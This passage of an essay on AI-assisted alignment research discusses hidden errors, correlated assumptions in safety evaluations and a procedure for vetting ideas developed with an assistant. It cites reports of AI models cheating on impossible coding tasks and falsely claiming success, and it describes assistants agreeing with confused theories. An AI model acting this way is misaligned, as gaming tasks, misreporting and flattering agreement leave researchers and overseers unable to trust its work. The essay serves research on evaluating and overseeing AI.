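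Human researchers make errors on these tasks too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the agents' errors to be harder to find. If developers train agents on human approval, training will tend to remove the errors that reviewers notice and leave the ones they miss. They mainly use "optimisation pressure" to mean this process. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would make and no reviewer would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", revealing to the model being tested that it is in a test. Eventually some arguments may use concepts that people can't follow.

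A safety assessment can also go wrong when every paper in it is individually sound. Suppose ten papers each report that a system passed a safety test. A safe system would pass each test 90% of the time and a dangerous one 30% of the time, and before reading the papers we think the two are equally likely. If the tests are independent, the chance that the system is dangerous after ten passes is only about 1 in 59,000.

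Now suppose all ten papers rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong. If it is wrong, a dangerous system passes each test as often as a safe one. Allowing for that possibility, the overall chance that the system is dangerous is about 1 in 11. Another hundred papers based on the same theory would hardly change this figure, because we couldn't use them to check whether the theory is right. These numbers are illustrative. Bowkis and colleagues give a similar example without numbers, and point out that researchers may not know which assumptions their papers share.

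The argument is strongest on this last point, which follows from the mathematics of probability and applies to human research too. The claim that AI errors will be harder to find than human ones is plausible but largely untested. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' reports that, on impossible programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29% of the time. They concede that many errors of this kind are still fairly easy to catch. Human reviewers also often miss errors in human research. Physicists widely accepted the luminiferous ether, a supposed medium for light waves, until experiment and a better theory led them to abandon it.

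### Can checkable research help with the rest?

Carlsmith is more hopeful, especially about automating the alignment research that people can evaluate by experiment or formal methods. Agents could then do a huge amount of that research, and Carlsmith wants much of it to go into better ways of evaluating conceptual work. The agents might test methods for breaking a hard judgement into easier ones, or study when skills a model learns on checkable tasks carry over to uncheckable ones. Anthropic's result on deception suggests that the first stage of this plan is realistic.

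Bowkis and colleagues find gaps in both methods. Breaking up a hard judgement usually leaves some parts that still need judgement, though it helps if each part is easier than the whole. To learn whether a skill has carried over to an uncheckable task, someone must either check performance on that task or have a theory that reliably predicts it. Carlsmith's plan therefore depends on agents making progress with these problems, which is possible but not certain.

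People can usually check a gap that an AI reviewer points out, but the commenter with the neurotransmitter example objected to Carlsmith that they usually can't check a report that nothing is missing. The commenter had already given models theories that contained a serious conceptual confusion and got only agreement.

The invented theory of value stiffness illustrates the difference. Suppose a reviewer in a fresh session objects that two identically behaving networks can have different stiffness. The researcher can confirm this with a network so small that it only multiplies its input by one weight, *a*, and then by another, *b*. Training aims for an output equal to the input. For an input of 1, the squared error is (ab − 1)², and where the error is zero, its curvature in the two weights adds up to

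2a² + 2b²

The total is 4 when both weights are 1, and about 200 when they are 10 and 0.1. Both networks return every input unchanged, yet by this formula the second is fifty times as "stiff" as the first. The formula therefore can't describe how a system behaves when its developers try to switch it off.

The assistant then suggests another measure of curvature that avoids this problem, and the reviewer finds nothing wrong with it. But the argument still has a serious gap, because nobody has explained why a system whose error rises sharply when its weights change would act to prevent people from changing them. The researcher therefore can't conclude from the reviewer's clean report that the argument has no serious gaps.

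Carlsmith answered that other fields face the same difficulty. Someone who asks an AI for a better way to design neural networks can test the suggestion without knowing whether the AI overlooked a better one. This answer works well when an incomplete result is still useful, but less well for an argument that a system is safe, where one overlooked gap can reverse the conclusion. Another participant proposed the more modest standard that an AI should be about as good as human researchers at raising important considerations.

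People can estimate how good an AI reviewer is by planting gaps in arguments. A colleague takes several sound arguments, removes an essential premise from some of them, and counts how many of the gaps the reviewer finds. Bowkis and colleagues propose something similar for whole collections of papers, with one team hiding errors and another trying to catch them. Suppose half of all new arguments contain a serious gap, and the reviewer never raises a false alarm. If it finds 80% of the planted gaps, a clean report reduces the chance of a gap from 50% to 17%. If it finds only 30%, the chance is still 41%. These figures are too optimistic if natural gaps are harder to find than planted ones. A second clean report from the same model adds little, because it tends to miss the same things.

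### A procedure for AI-assisted ideas

A researcher who has developed an idea with an AI assistant can take four steps before showing it to anyone else, though some of these steps have much more evidence behind them than others.

| Step | Evidence that it helps |
|---|---|
| Submit the idea to a fresh session that gives no sign of who wrote it | Advice from experienced users. The LessWrong guide cites no experiment on hiding authorship |
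| Ask for the strongest refutation as well as the strongest defence | One small experiment in which arguments on both sides went with the lowest false trust, and Greenblatt's experience with reviewers |
| Fix predictions in advance | Standard scientific practice, but none of these studies tested it on people working with AI |
| Reconstruct the idea unaided | The best supported: experiments on explaining everyday devices, on jargon and on learning with chatbots |

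The researcher should make predictions first, because the later steps can change what they would predict. If the idea has no experimental consequences yet, the researcher can predict what it implies for three cases that never came up in the conversation, or which objection a specialist will raise. The predictions should be the researcher's own, since an assistant can easily produce a list that fits any result.

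A plain summary works better for the fresh session than the assistant's polished draft, because polished write-ups misled Greenblatt's reviewers. The summary should leave out the author's name and the original assistant's verdict. It also helps to tell the reviewer what kind of fault to look for, such as a step that assumes the conclusion or a term that changes its meaning. A researcher who asks only for a refutation will get one whether the idea is good or bad. To judge how much that refutation means, they can submit two other arguments in the same format, one that specialists accept and one that specialists have refuted, and compare the three replies. A refutation counts for more if it identifies a step that the researcher can check by hand, as the two small networks do.

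The researcher should wait at least until the next day before reconstructing the argument. They then write it from memory with the conversation closed, without using any term the assistant introduced, and answer a question about a variation on the original case. If they find a gap, they should describe it in their own words before asking the assistant to fill it. Reconstruction tests the researcher's understanding and not the idea, since people can accurately reconstruct a false theory. It also rules out, at least for now, any correct argument too complicated for a person to follow. A researcher who can't reconstruct such an argument may still have good reason to believe it, for example if a computer has checked the proof, but shouldn't claim to understand it.

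The researcher who invented value stiffness could probably write "the error rises sharply when the weights change, and so the system…" but not finish the sentence. An AI assistant could finish it fluently in a second or two, so the researcher has to try it alone first.
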